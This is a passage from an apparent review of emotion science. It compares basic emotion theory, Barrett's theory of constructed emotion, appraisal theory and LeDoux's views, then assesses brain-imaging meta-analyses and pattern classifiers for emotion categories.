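If the brain makes categories to suit the occasion, it makes emotion categories that way too. A person may get angry in order to remove an obstacle, punish someone, win a negotiation, look powerful or feel part of a group. Shouting might serve one of these goals and icy politeness another. The woman whose opening paragraph the assistant rewrote might type "fine, do it your way" to punish the assistant, or to end an argument she expects to lose. Both could be episodes of anger, though they call for different facial expressions and bodily preparation.

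Barrett and Lida describe an emotion category as a population, an idea they take from Charles Darwin's account of species. Before Darwin, many naturalists thought each species had an unchanging type from which individuals strayed. Darwin treated a species as a collection of varied individuals, suited to their surroundings to different degrees. The biologist Ernst Mayr later called this view "population thinking". An average can summarise such a collection without describing any member, just as the average American household had 2.53 people in 2020. Barrett and Lida think the typical angry face is a summary of the same kind.

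They do not think the variation is random. Each person has something like a vocabulary of angers that suit different situations, and people from similar backgrounds may have similar vocabularies. Fear can take several typical forms even in one person, because fear of a bee sting and fear of rejection by a lover call for different actions. A researcher who averages across these forms could miss the patterns that matter most.

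Barrett and Lida argue that these episodes need not share any one feature that makes them all fear. The similarities that unite a category vary with the person and the situation, and they usually concern what the episode is for rather than what it looks like. The psychologist William Hunt went further in 1941, writing that the only universal element in an emotional situation is that everyone reports it with the same word.

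This is the hardest part of the theory to accept. People usually understand each other when they talk about fear, which suggests that their categories overlap a good deal. Barrett and Lida can explain the overlap by shared situations and learning. But the more the categories overlap, the less their account differs from the view that fear has a loose common core.

### Degeneracy

If the man is frightened in the park twice, with the same heart rate, freezing and feeling, different groups of neurons could still have produced the two episodes. Biologists use the term degeneracy when different structures do the same job. For example, different antibodies can bind to the same target, and when researchers disable selected genes in animals, up to 30% of individuals may still show the trait that those genes normally help to produce.

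Degeneracy is useful because a system with several ways of doing something can survive the loss of one. Barrett therefore expects evolution to have favoured brains that can produce fear in more than one way over brains with a single fear circuit. The same neurons can also take part in different emotions, depending on what the rest of the brain is doing.

If different brain routes can produce the same emotion, a property called degeneracy, two equally frightened people could show different brain activity, and a person who loses a brain region might still feel fear. Barrett and Lida admit that emotion researchers have rarely studied degeneracy directly. Constructionists can also use it to explain almost any failure to find a fixed pattern of brain activity. To support the theory, researchers would need to show different routes producing the same emotion, in addition to failing to find one common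 route.

### How a child learns anger

Children have to learn emotion categories from examples that may look nothing alike. A girl might hear that her father is angry when he shouts at another driver, that her brother is angry when he shuts himself in his room, and that she is angry herself when she throws a cup. Hearing the same word each time gives her a reason to look for something these events share. She might notice that in each case someone wanted something and another person got in the way.

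In *Developing an Understanding of Emotion Categories*, Hoemann, Wu and colleagues (2020) call emotion categories abstract because the members of each category share a function more than an appearance. Food is also an abstract category. Grasshoppers are food in some cultures and pests in others, and children learn which they are in their own culture without finding a physical feature common to all foods.

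The theory's account of learning relies mainly on studies of objects. Infants tend to group different-looking objects if an adult gives them the same name, and to separate identical objects if the names differ. By six months, they seem to know what some words refer to. They sometimes learn a word better when they hear it spoken in different ways. Being able to sit up also helps, because a baby with both hands free can explore objects and learn things about them that she could not learn by looking.

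Children also learn quickly what faces mean in a new setting. Barrett and Lida describe research in which young children learned new ways to categorise facial movements from about 12 minutes of experience. Barrett and Lida think cultures pass on emotion concepts in this way, as parents' words and actions shape children who later shape children of their own. The concepts help people regulate their own bodies and make people more predictable to one another.

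### Three common misreadings

In *Context Reconsidered*, Barrett (2022) calls emotions "physically real". Each episode involves changes in the brain and usually in the rest of the body. She denies that a bodily change is anger by itself, apart from any brain that gives it that meaning. Some readers conclude that if the brain constructs emotions, they are not real. *Going Native. Emotion Science in the Twenty-First Century* attributes to her the view that emotions are cognitive constructs with no "rock-bottom, fact-of-the-matter level".

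A dandelion, for example, exists whatever anyone thinks, but it is a weed to a gardener who wants a lawn and an ingredient to a cook making a salad. The gardener can be correct to call it a weed even though nothing in its cells makes it one. Barrett's view of emotion does have an uncomfortable consequence, which the misreading exaggerates. Barrett and Lida suggest that when a scientist sees a fly freeze and calls it afraid, the fear may be real for the scientist but not for the fly, whose brain may be unable to form the concept of fear.

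The brain constructs categories automatically and continuously, so calling an emotion "constructed" does not mean that the person chose it. The man in the park has no more control over his sudden fear than Ekman would expect. He could not decide to feel excited as the dog ran at him, but spending time with friendly dogs might change what he feels in future by giving his brain different experiences to draw on.

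The third mistake is to overlook the role of biology in the theory, which holds that emotions help regulate the heart, hormones and immune system. Like basic emotion theorists, Barrett and Lida think evolution shaped the human capacity for emotion, but they disagree about what people inherit through their genes. In their view, genes help build a brain that can form abstract categories and learn from other people, while culture supplies much of the information about which emotions to construct.

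Others object that the theory gives society too small a role. *The relational ground of emotion*, which approaches the subject from the African philosophy of Ubuntu, argues that Barrett still locates construction in the individual brain and body. Barrett and Lida answer that brains make meaning together and that their theory can accommodate cultures in which emotions happen between people. However, the mechanism they describe in most detail operates within one person's brain.

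### Are the predictions too vague?

If anger can involve almost any facial expression, heart rate or pattern of brain activity, it is hard to see what could prove the theory wrong. Barrett and Lida add to this problem when they write that existing evidence, including findings that favour their opponents, is consistent with constructionism and mostly predicted by it. They also argue that most published studies cannot test the theory rigorously, because researchers designed them to find stable types of emotion. They may be right, but the theory then gains little support from those studies, since their results could not have counted against it.

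They reply that the theory predicts structured variation, which researchers can look for. A study would have to follow the same people through many situations, measure their bodies, actions and goals, and group the episodes from the data without deciding in advance which belong together. If the same pattern for anger kept appearing across people, situations and cultures, that would be strong evidence against the theory. If patterns depended on the person and the situation, the theory of constructed emotion would do better than a theory with one pattern per emotion. Barrett and Lida say the two sides differ over how much variation to expect, but they give no figure. They ask how much basic emotion theory can accommodate before it fails, which is also a fair question about their own theory.

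Some constructionists have begun to derive narrower predictions. In several experiments, people remembered disgusting pictures better than frightening ones. Basic emotion theorists suggest this is because signs of disease are subtle and so need more attention. West and colleagues propose studying how such effects vary with a person's emotion concepts, situation and culture. If the advantage for disgust stayed the same regardless of these factors, constructionists would need to explain why.

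### Where is the evidence from infants?

The theory makes learning essential to emotion, so early development should provide some of its best evidence, but so far it provides little. Hoemann and colleagues say that researchers do not yet understand well how and when infants begin to form emotion categories, which is partly why they look at how infants learn about objects. That may be a poor guide to how children learn about emotions, because an episode of anger passes, often without anyone naming it, and a child cannot pick it up and examine it.

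Infants of four or five months can tell a posed smile from a posed frown. Hoemann and colleagues argue that this need not mean emotion categories are inborn, because infants could tell the faces apart without knowing what they mean. They may be responding to whether the teeth show, how pleasant the face looks or how unfamiliar it is. Between 12 and 18 months, children avoid a new object if a parent reacts to it badly, but this may show only that they recognise an unpleasant reaction.

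These are good reasons to doubt that the infant studies support basic emotion theory, but they do not show that children acquire anger by learning the concept. To show that, researchers would have to follow children as they learn emotion words and find that the children's own episodes of emotion change as a result. A change in how children describe or sort faces would not be enough, because a basic emotion theorist could say that they had only learned names for what they already felt.

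### How much depends on predictive processing?

Barrett could be right that emotions vary but wrong about the mechanism that produces them. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* argues that the evidence does not support giving interoception such a large role, and that she neglects rewards and punishments. It defends a rival theory, developed by the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls, in which rewards and punishers produce emotional states, which give a person goals to pursue. On this view, a child who fears a dog wants to get away from it because the dog signals something punishing.

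Constructionists can answer part of this. Barrett and Lida include reward, value and goals among the features the brain uses to build an episode. But they treat these as summaries that the brain computes, whereas Rolls begins with them. Including reward among the features therefore does not settle whether it is a starting point for explaining emotion or something that itself needs explaining.

Predictive processing also comes in several forms. In many accounts the brain works to reduce prediction errors, while Barrett and Miller think it may work to limit the body's energy use. Caria and Pezzulo, in *Emotion and allostatic control*, also connect emotion with prediction and allostasis, but they do so to explain how people regulate their emotions. Evidence that the brain predicts its inputs would fit all of these accounts, so it cannot show that Barrett's is the right one.

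Part of the theory would survive if the predictive account proved wrong. Barrett argued in 2006, before she adopted that account, that people make emotions with learned concepts. She could return to a version of that view, and the evidence that episodes of anger vary would be unaffected. But she would lose her explanation of how a concept can prepare the heart and muscles before a person knows what is happening, and without it the theory would be much closer to one about how people label their feelings.

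## Positions between the two theories

Part of the disagreement between basic emotion theorists and constructionists is about words. Suppose two people watch a dog growl over a bone. One calls the dog angry. The other, following Barrett, says that a dog without a concept of anger cannot be angry. If both expect the dog to bite anyone who reaches for the bone, and both expect the same activity in its heart and brain, they disagree only about how to use the word "angry". They would disagree about the dog itself if they expected different observations.

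Several theories lie somewhere between the two. The oldest of them, appraisal theory, starts from what a person wants.

### Appraisal theory

The psychologist Magda Arnold argued in 1960 that emotions begin with an appraisal, a quick judgement of whether something is good or bad for the person making it. When an airline cancels a flight, for example, a man who dreaded the trip may feel relieved, while a woman who will now miss her sister's wedding may be furious. These judgements need not be deliberate or even conscious.

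Richard Lazarus divided appraisal into two parts. In primary appraisal, people judge whether anything they care about is at stake. In secondary appraisal, they judge who is responsible and what they can do about it. In a 1964 experiment, he and his colleagues showed people a film of a painful initiation rite with different commentaries. Viewers sweated more when the commentary emphasized the pain than when it denied any harm or described the rite with scientific detachment. The footage was the same, so the difference must have come from how viewers interpreted it. But sweating mainly tracks arousal, so the experiment shows that appraisal affects how strongly people react, and is weaker evidence that it affects which emotion they have.

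Klaus Scherer breaks appraisal into a series of checks, in which the brain assesses whether an event is relevant, what it means for the person's goals, whether they can cope with it and whether it fits their standards. Each check alters the body and face a little. In his account, "anger" is a name for one common combination of results, and there are as many emotions as combinations. Agnes Moors goes further and doubts that categories such as anger explain much. In her account, people notice a gap between their situation and a goal, then choose the action that seems most likely to close it without unacceptable drawbacks.

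*Investigating Emotion Perception via the Two-Dimensional Affect and Feeling Space* (2021) groups appraisal theory with basic emotion theory because in both, a trigger leads to a distinct emotion and a chain of reactions. This grouping fits Lazarus reasonably well, but Scherer and Moors expect about as much variety as Barrett does.

The pairings below are typical of the theory, though few appraisal theorists would treat them as strict rules.

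| Appraisal | Typical emotion | What an observer might infer |
|---|---|---|
| Someone is blocking something I want | Anger | The person wants what the other is blocking |
| Something bad may happen and I may be unable to stop it | Fear | The person wants to avoid it |
| I have lost something and can't get it back | Sadness | The person was attached to it |
| The bad thing I expected did not happen | Relief | The person wanted to avoid it |
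| I did something that I think is wrong | Guilt | The person holds a standard and broke it |

Appraisal theory ties emotion to preference more directly than basic emotion theory or constructed emotion does, because it explains every emotion partly by the person's goals. It therefore provides an assumption linking emotions to preferences, which is why engineers who build computational models of emotion often start from it. By contrast, Ekman's appraisal mechanism mainly compares events with situations that mattered in the past, and Barrett and Lida deny that appraisals cause emotions.

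Guilt can be evidence that a person holds a value they didn't act on. A man who works instead of going to his mother's birthday party evidently preferred to work. If he feels guilty afterwards, he probably also thinks he should have gone.

An observer still has to know what a person believes to infer their goal from their emotion. Suppose the woman whose opening paragraph the assistant rewrote is angry because she thinks it deleted a caveat, when it only moved the caveat to the next page. If the assistant knew about her mistake, it could infer from her anger that she wants the caveat kept. If it assumed she had read the new version correctly, it would look for some other reason for her anger.

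Much of the evidence for the pairings comes from asking people to remember an emotion and describe how they saw the situation. A constructionist can reply that the answers show what people have learned to mean by "anger", not what caused the emotion. This is a serious objection to the claim that appraisals cause emotions, but it matters less for understanding what people say. If English speakers mostly say "I'm angry" when someone has got in their way, the remark is evidence of a blocked goal on either theory.

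### LeDoux on threat and fear

The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux spent decades studying how rats learn to freeze at a sound that has preceded an electric shock. He and other researchers found that signals about the sound enter the amygdala, a small structure deep in each side of the brain, through one group of cells. Another group sends out the signals that control freezing and changes in the body. Novels, films and T-shirts then made the amygdala famous as the brain's "fear centre". People introduced LeDoux at lectures as having discovered how the amygdala produces feelings of fear, though he had never claimed to have done so.

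LeDoux (2022), in *As soon as there was life, there was danger*, calls the amygdala's network a defensive survival circuit and argues that conscious fear comes from the cortex. When a hiker sees a snake, information about it takes two routes through her brain. One leads to the amygdala, which makes her freeze and speeds up her heart. The other leads to the cortex, which combines the sight of the snake with memories of similar situations and signals from her pounding heart to form a model of the situation. This model supplies the content of her conscious fear. In LeDoux's account, the feeling of fear did not cause her to freeze, though she may say it did.

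He bases this partly on experiments in which people saw threats too briefly to notice them. Their amygdalas and bodies responded, but they reported no fear, and healthy participants in later studies reported no feelings even when researchers pressed them. This is good evidence that a threat response can occur without reported fear, but weaker evidence that the two have separate sources, because a briefly shown picture may cause too little fear to notice.

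LeDoux concludes that all organisms face danger but not all of them feel fear. Even bacteria move away from harmful molecules, and we can explain this without supposing that they are afraid. Humans fear starvation on a mountain top, a diagnosis or the loss of a job, and he doubts that an innate response to predators could explain all of these fears. He also wants researchers to rename the procedure he used with rats from "fear conditioning" to "threat conditioning".

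He places his theory between the other two. He believes in innate circuits with specific jobs, as basic emotion theorists do, and he thinks people assemble conscious fear from memory and concepts, as constructionists do. But he describes constructionism as the view that people build emotions from valence and arousal, which fits Russell's early theory better than Barrett's current one.

Critics object from both sides. According to *Going Native. Emotion Science in the Twenty-First Century*, Barrett thinks that linking a basic survival state to felt fear repeats the old mistake of looking for a biological state behind the emotion. Fanselow (2018), in *Emotion, motivation and function*, defines fear as the whole system that evolved for defence against predators, including behaviour, bodily changes and experience. He and LeDoux disagree partly about what the word "fear" should mean, but also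 about whether one system produces both freezing and the feeling of fear.

Panksepp's disagreement with LeDoux is harder to resolve because researchers can measure an animal's behaviour and brain activity but cannot observe its feelings directly. LeDoux accepts that circuits beneath the cortex drive behaviour and disputes only whether their activity is felt, as *Affect before diagnosis* (2026) points out. *The Four Realms of Existence. A New Theory of Being Human*, a 2026 review of LeDoux's book of that name, asks why he gives feelings no role in the older parts of the nervous system, when the neuroscientist Damasio thinks feelings such as hunger and pain help animals regulate their bodies.

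Because of this distinction, LeDoux (2014) suggests that conscious and non-conscious symptoms of anxiety may need different treatments. The distinction also affects what an observer can infer from the body. A woman with a fear of flying may board a plane to see grandchildren she badly misses, even though her heart is racing. Her heart rate reveals a response to threat, but an observer who used it to infer her preferences would wrongly conclude that she wants to stay home.

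### One theory for emotion and another for feeling

In 2023 van Heijst and colleagues used a similar distinction to try to reconcile the two theories. They defined an emotion as a bodily response to an outside event that promotes survival, and a feeling as the mental representation of the bodily changes during an emotion. They argued that, under these definitions, basic emotion theory explains emotions and the theory of constructed emotion explains feelings.

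They compared the theories using four questions that the biologist Niko Tinbergen asked about behaviour: how it works, how it develops in an individual, what it is good for and how it evolved. Answers to different questions need not conflict. A biologist who explains birdsong by hormones does not contradict one who explains it by the advantage of attracting a mate.

An experiment has been cited as evidence that bodily responses and feelings can occur separately. People saw happy or angry faces for 30 milliseconds, each followed immediately by a neutral face that masked it. They were unaware of the first face, but their facial muscles reacted differently to happy and angry ones. This supports a distinction between reacting to a face and being aware of it, but it does not show that anger is a distinct emotion, because the muscles might have responded only to whether the face was pleasant.

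The main problem with the proposal is the order of events. A feeling can represent bodily changes only if they are already under way, but Barrett thinks that when the man in the park meets the dog, the category his brain applies helps to speed up his heart. In her theory, the feeling has no separate bodily emotion to represent. Van Heijst and her co-authors noted that constructionists also explain bodily states, but they treated those states as building blocks of feelings.

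Barrett and fifteen colleagues replied that dividing emotion into objective bodily states and subjective feelings relies on misleading simplifications and misrepresents their theory. They said this had led to factual errors and an oversimplified view of evolution. They called the two theories "intrinsically irreconcilable", because the theories start from incommensurate assumptions and need different methods of evaluation.

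The first objection is convincing, but the last claim seems too strong, because the two sides can agree on how to interpret at least one possible result. If the same pattern for anger recurred across people, situations and cultures, both would count it as evidence for basic emotion theory.

In their reply, *Beyond Right and Wrong*, van Heijst, Ploeger and Kret (2025) declined to say which camp is right. They kept the distinction but presented it as a difference of emphasis, while acknowledging that the theories are fundamentally different. They also agreed that researchers should be careful about applying human emotion categories to chimpanzees, which may have emotions that humans fail to recognise, but they want to use the same terms for behaviour that has a similar form and function in both species.

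One proposal is to study small components of emotion, such as a movement of the mouth, across species and contexts. In tense encounters, many primates, including humans, draw back their lips to appease a rival. A smile can accompany many feelings, but in that setting it seems to have a particular function. An employee who smiles at a shouting manager probably wants the shouting to stop, whatever she feels. This is a promising way to study signals, but it does not answer Barrett's objection, because a difference of emphasis cannot settle whether a concept helped to raise a person's heart rate.

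### Innate behaviours and learned concepts

In *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, a review of Barrett's book *How Emotions Are Made*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that Ekman mostly describes innate behaviours and Barrett mostly describes learned emotion concepts. He thinks the hypothalamus and brainstem, which lie beneath the cortex, control innate behaviours such as vomiting, laughing and the smile that draws in the skin around the eyes, while the cortex stores the emotion concepts people learn. His account of human values uses the same division.

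He thinks Ekman and Barrett are each right to reject an extreme view. Ekman argues against the idea that facial expressions are purely social conventions, and any link between expressions and situations that holds across cultures refutes it. Barrett argues against the idea that each emotion word matches one innate programme, and any imperfection in the link refutes that. Because the real link is partial, both can find evidence for their arguments in a remote culture.

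After Barrett commented on the post, Byrnes added an update. He reports that she complained he had caricatured the view she opposes, and that she also rejects some weaker claims. He says this affects nothing else in the post, but it weakens his conclusion that she and Ekman mostly talk past each other. If one of those weaker claims is that anger has an innate signal that only makes anger more probable, she really disagrees with Keltner and Cowen.

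Byrnes compares Barrett's focus on concepts to an anatomy textbook that keeps interrupting its chapter on hand bones to discuss how cultures name body parts. He acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because naming a body part doesn't change it, while someone who has learned that mourners get sleepy may become sleepy after a death. He therefore proposes a loop in which innate behaviours train the brain's predictions, and those predictions can later help to trigger the behaviours. For example, a person might cry at a funeral partly because their brain has learned to expect crying there. Because the loop gives concepts some influence over the body, it is harder for a constructionist to dismiss than a simple split between emotion and feeling.

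One reader objected that laughter is not an emotion, because people also laugh from nerves, and that "fear" covers freezing, fleeing and fighting, which involve different bodily states. Byrnes agreed, and he thought Ekman should have gone further and denied that fearful experiences form a family. That concedes a good deal to Barrett, because it leaves open why people group such different responses under one word, and she has an explanation.

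Another reader remembered feeling emotions such as *Schadenfreude*, pleasure at someone else's misfortune, long before learning words for them. This would refute a theory that emotions require words, but Barrett's theory requires concepts, and Byrnes guesses that she would accept that a person can have an emotion concept without a name for it.

### Where they expect different facts

Ekman expected each emotion to have its own pattern of activity in the brain, while Barrett expects the patterns to depend on the person and situation. The disagreement has narrowed because, according to van Heijst and colleagues, basic emotion researchers no longer look for a single brain region for each emotion. Van Heijst and colleagues also report that studies have found no distinctive pattern of automatic bodily activity for anger as a whole, but have found patterns for narrower kinds, such as anger in self-defence.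 A basic emotion theorist can call these narrower kinds subtypes of anger, while a constructionist can call them responses to particular situations. Finding the same subtypes in people with very different upbringings would favour basic emotion theory.

They also disagree about whether any emotion has a dedicated circuit. A circuit is necessary for fear if nobody can be afraid without it, and sufficient if activating it makes someone afraid. Panksepp thought activating the FEAR system produces both the behaviour and the feeling. LeDoux expects a defensive circuit to produce the behaviour but not, by itself, the feeling. Barrett's idea of degeneracy implies that no single circuit is necessary, and she would not expect one to be sufficient either. Adolphs (2013), in *The Biology of Fear*, notes that studies of rodents show highly specific fear circuits while human brain imaging seems to show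 the opposite. Some of that conflict may disappear if researchers state whether they mean freezing or feeling afraid.

The third disagreement is about whether a signal means the same thing everywhere. Basic emotion theorists expect a scowl to be a sign of anger in every culture, and constructionists do not. But a movement could also recur everywhere because it is useful. Commenters on Byrnes's post tried narrowing their eyes to test whether it helped them see, and got different results. Byrnes gave a 25% chance that narrowing the eyes in anger has a vision-related reason, and an 80% chance that widening them in fear does, though he was very confident that both reactions are innate.

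In Scherer's theory, a lowered brow could instead reflect the single appraisal that something is in the way. That would explain why people scowl both when angry and when concentrating. If he is right, the woman's scowl shows that something about the new paragraph is giving her trouble, but not whether she is angry.

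## Do emotion categories have their own patterns in the brain and body?

Ekman had little data when he predicted that each emotion has a unique pattern of brain activity. Researchers have since scanned thousands of people as they looked at frightened faces, watched sad films or remembered arguments, and supporters of both theories cite the results.

### What a brain scan measures

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen. When neurons in one part of the brain become more active, more oxygen-rich blood flows to it over the next few seconds. The scanner records these changes in many thousands of voxels, small cubes of brain that are usually two or three millimetres across. Older studies often used positron emission tomography (PET), which follows a radioactive tracer in the blood.

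Researchers then compare the signal in two conditions. They call part of the amygdala active, for example, if its signal is stronger when people look at fearful faces than when they look at neutral ones. Comparing fearful faces with angry ones might give a different result.

People in a scanner have to lie still on their backs, and *The Discrete Emotions Questionnaire* cites evidence that this posture weakens some of the bodily responses that go with emotions. Many participants may also not feel the emotion being studied. For example, a woman who looks at a photograph of a frightened stranger recognises fear but may not feel it herself.

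Many of these studies scanned only eight to fifteen people, so a single result can easily be a fluke. A meta-analysis pools many studies to find which results recur. Papers usually publish the coordinates of peaks, the points where activity was strongest. If peaks from studies of fear cluster in the amygdala far more than they would by chance, fear and amygdala activity are probably linked.

### Similar evidence, opposite conclusions

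Vytal and Hamann (2010), in *Neuroimaging Support for Discrete Neural Correlates of Basic Emotions*, pooled 83 studies of fear, anger, disgust, sadness and happiness. For each emotion, they replaced every activation peak with a blurred ball and added up the balls across studies to map where the peaks overlapped. They compared each map with 5,000 maps made from randomly placed peaks, then subtracted the emotions' maps from one another in pairs.

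Each emotion had places where its peaks overlapped more than chance would explain. The largest was in the left amygdala for fear, in the right insula and nearby frontal cortex for disgust, and near the midline of the frontal lobe for sadness. All ten pairs of emotions differed somewhere in the brain. Vytal and Hamann concluded that the evidence fits basic emotion theory. An earlier meta-analysis, which divided the brain into only eight sectors, had not distinguished happiness from sadness. Vytal and Hamann could distinguish them when they applied their own method to the same studies.

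But the left amygdala also appears in the maps for disgust and anger. Those clusters were much smaller, at 1,352 cubic millimetres for disgust and 128 for anger, compared with 5,616 for fear.

In *The brain basis of emotion* (2012), Lindquist, Wager and colleagues, including Barrett, treated this kind of overlap as decisive. They pooled studies published between 1990 and 2007 and set a stricter test. To count as the seat of fear, a region would have to be active in every episode of fear and in no episode of any other emotion. For each small area of the brain, they counted how often studies of one emotion reported activity within ten millimetres, and compared this with the average for the other emotions.

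No region passed, because every region that was active for one emotion was also active for at least one other. Unlike Vytal and Hamann, they separated studies in which people perceived an emotion from studies in which people felt one, and this changed the result for the amygdala. Compared with the rest of the brain, it was especially active when people perceived fear in others. When people felt afraid themselves, it was no more active than chance would predict. It was more consistently active when they felt disgusted.

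Lindquist and colleagues suggest that the amygdala responds to anything new, uncertain or important, including the unfamiliar pictures that researchers use to evoke disgust. The anterior insula, the supposed disgust region, also responds to more than disgust. Barrett reports in *Four criteria for localizing emotions to specific brain regions*, part of the notes to her book *How Emotions Are Made*, that it was active in 27% of the sadness studies. It is also active when people are in pain, taste something or listen to someone speak.

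The two teams disagree less about the brain than their conclusions suggest. Suppose that 60% of fear studies, 40% of disgust studies and 20% of anger studies report activity in some region. A researcher who compares fear with anger will find a clear difference and rightly conclude that the region helps distinguish them, while one who asks whether the region is specific to fear will rightly conclude that it isn't.

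Celeghin, Diano and colleagues (2017), in *Basic Emotions in Human Neuroscience*, argue that basic emotion theory never required each emotion to have its own brain region. They think a region can do different jobs depending on which other regions are active with it, much as the letter A can help spell both "fear" and "anger". If they are right, Lindquist and colleagues refuted only the simplest version of the theory. Lindquist and colleagues partly anticipated this objection, acknowledging that they were testing a hypothesis with very specific requirements against a more flexible one.

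Hamann also came to reject the simplest version; *The Discrete Emotions Questionnaire* quotes him as writing that imaging studies had "ruled out simple one-to-one mappings between emotions and brain regions". But looking for networks instead of single regions makes basic emotion theory harder to test. Ekman's claim would now require a combination of regions that are active together only in fear. A list of regions that are often active in fear cannot show that such a combination exists.

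### Recognising emotions from whole patterns

Researchers look for such combinations with pattern classifiers, which are programs that learn from labelled examples, such as brain scans marked "fear" or "anger", and then label new scans. A classifier can use information from the whole brain at once, so it doesn't have to distinguish the emotions by activity in a single region.

Wager, Kang and colleagues (2015), in *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses*, built a classifier from 148 published studies with 2,159 participants in total. For each of five emotions, the model described where peaks of brain activity tend to fall and which peaks tend to occur together. To test it, the researchers left out one study at a time, trained the model on the rest and used it to predict which emotion the missing study was about. The predictions were right 66% of the time on average,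 compared with 20% for guessing, and accuracy ranged from 43% for anger to 86% for fear. A simpler classifier that ignored relations between regions was right only 35% of the time, which suggests that the combinations of regions carry much of the information.

The model might have been detecting the experimenters' methods instead of the emotions. About 90% of the fear studies used images, compared with half of the sadness studies, which were much more likely to ask people to recall something sad. The model could therefore do quite well by distinguishing people who were looking at images from people who were remembering. When Wager and colleagues controlled for the way each study induced emotion, average accuracy fell only to 61%, and the type of stimulus alone predicted the emotion 32% of the time. The methods therefore explain some of the result, but probably not most of it.

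Wager and colleagues, again including Barrett, found a distinctive pattern for each of five emotions but took the result as evidence against theories of dedicated emotion systems. The patterns extended across much of the brain and involved regions that also serve memory, attention and perception. The researchers also concluded that emotions are not located mainly beneath the cortex, which would count against Panksepp. Celeghin and colleagues find it odd to treat five distinctive patterns as evidence against basic emotions. Their objection is reasonable, because Ekman predicted distinctive patterns. But he also predicted that everyone would share them, which this study could not test well because most of the participants were of European descent.

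Classifying studies also falls short of recognising a person's emotion. Kassam, Markey and colleagues (2013) came closer in *Identifying Emotions on the Basis of Neural Activation*. They asked method actors to put themselves into nine emotional states, including envy, lust, pride and shame. Their classifier identified the states well above chance from other scans of the same actor and from scans of other actors. It still worked when the researchers induced emotion in a different way. However, actors may be unusually good at producing clear examples of an emotion, which people have no reason to do in everyday life.

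Philip Kragel and Kevin LaBar also told emotional states apart in 2015, using music and films to evoke them. In *Distributed affective space represents multiple emotion categories*, Saarimäki and colleagues tested 14 emotions, including some that no basic emotion theorist would call basic, and their classifier could distinguish 12. Guessing among 14 would be right about 7% of the time, so a classifier can clearly beat chance and still be wrong about most episodes. The range of emotions is also a problem for basic emotion theory, because if a classifier can recognise both gratitude and fear, a recognisable pattern is not evidence that evolution gave an emotion a special status.

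### How weak signals add up

A classifier can tell fear from anger in brain activity even if the brain has no separate place for each, as a simple calculation shows.

A voxel might respond slightly more in anger than in fear, with averages that differ by only a fifth of the signal's standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies between episodes (d′ = 0.2). If the variation follows a bell curve and the two emotions are equally common, the best rule is to guess "anger" whenever the signal is above the midpoint between the averages. This rule is right Φ(d′/2) of the time, where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Here that is Φ(0.1), or 54%, barely better than chance.

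Now take 100 such voxels, each with its own independent random variation. When a classifier adds up their signals, the differences between anger and fear add in full, but the random variation partly cancels out. The total difference grows 100 times, while the standard deviation grows only 10 times, the square root of 100:

d′ for all 100 voxels = 0.2 × √100 = 2

accuracy = Φ(2/2) = Φ(1) ≈ 84%

The classifier is now right in about five out of six cases, although no voxel is dedicated to either emotion and the activity in any single voxel differs very little between the two.

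The result of this calculation depends heavily on the voxels varying independently. Real voxels vary together, because neighbouring ones share blood vessels and a small head movement affects many at once. If every pair had a correlation of just 0.1, adding up their signals would give an accuracy of only 62%. Classifiers can sometimes do better by weighting voxels differently, particularly if some respond more in fear and others more in anger. The example shows that decoding can work without a dedicated region, but it doesn't rule one out, because a classifier would also succeed if it had found a region that was active only in fear.

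### Does any single episode show the pattern?

In 2017 Elizabeth Clark-Polner, Barrett and a colleague raised another objection to using classifiers as evidence for basic emotions. They argued that the pattern a classifier learns is a statistical summary that no single episode has to match. Barrett's theory describes the typical angry face in the same way.

For example, suppose that a third of angry episodes activate only area A, a third only area B and a third only area C, while fear activates none of them. A classifier that answered "anger" whenever any of the three was active would always be right. Averaged across all the angry episodes, the brain scans would show weak activity in all three areas. A researcher might publish that average as the pattern for anger, even though no one in the study ever had it.

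A defender of basic emotions can reply that a classifier can't succeed unless the episodes have something in common. Kassam and colleagues' classifier worked on actors whose scans it had not learned from, so the regularities can't have been entirely personal. This is a good argument against the view that every episode is unique, but constructionists expect some structure too, at least among people from similar backgrounds. In the example, the classifier would succeed with new people as long as they also had one of the three kinds of anger.

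Accuracy alone therefore can't settle the argument, so researchers also need to compare individual episodes to see whether two of a person's angry memories produce more similar patterns than an angry memory and a sad one.

### Eight predictions, one experiment

Gündem, Potočnik and colleagues (2022) made that comparison in *The neurobiological basis of affect is consistent with psychological construction theory*. Each of the 37 adult participants chose two angry, two sad, two happy and two neutral events from their own life. Typical events were an argument, a death and the birth of a child. In the scanner, participants saw a word that stood for one of the events, then closed their eyes and tried to relive that event for about a minute.

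The team had set out eight predictions in advance, six from basic emotion theory and two from psychological construction. Barrett co-authored this study too.

| Prediction | Theory it came from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each emotion activates areas that the others don't | Basic emotion | No |
| Two events with the same emotion activate the same areas | Basic emotion | Only for happiness, mostly outside areas linked to emotion |
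| Patterns for the same emotion are more alike than patterns for different ones, measured against neutral memories | Basic emotion | No |
| Different people activate the same areas in the same emotion | Basic emotion | Under 20% of people shared any one area |
| Different people's patterns are more alike when they share an emotion | Basic emotion | Yes for happiness and for all emotions pooled; partly for anger; no for sadness |
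| Different emotions activate overlapping areas | Construction | Yes, across much of the brain |
| People who activate an area strongly in one emotion do so in others | Construction | Yes, across much of the brain |
| Patterns for the same emotion are more alike than patterns for different ones, measured against rest | Basic emotion | Only for anger |

Gündem and colleagues concluded that the results favour construction, but the two constructionist predictions that succeeded add little support for it. Participants recalled their past with their eyes shut in every condition, and the team acknowledges that this may explain some of the overlap. Basic emotion theorists would also expect recalling a funeral and recalling a wedding to have much in common.

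Basic emotion theory's failed predictions are more informative, especially the lack of resemblance between two events with the same emotion. But the team analysed at most 36 people, with two events per emotion, and could easily have missed a modest resemblance. If emotions last only seconds, as Ekman thought, a minute's recording could also contain several bursts of anger with some sadness or wandering thoughts in between. Gündem and colleagues say that if participants felt several emotions during one memory, this could have biased the results towards constructed emotion theory. *Dynamic fMRI networks of human emotion* (Janssen et al., 2026) avoids averaging over a whole episode by following brain networks from moment to moment.

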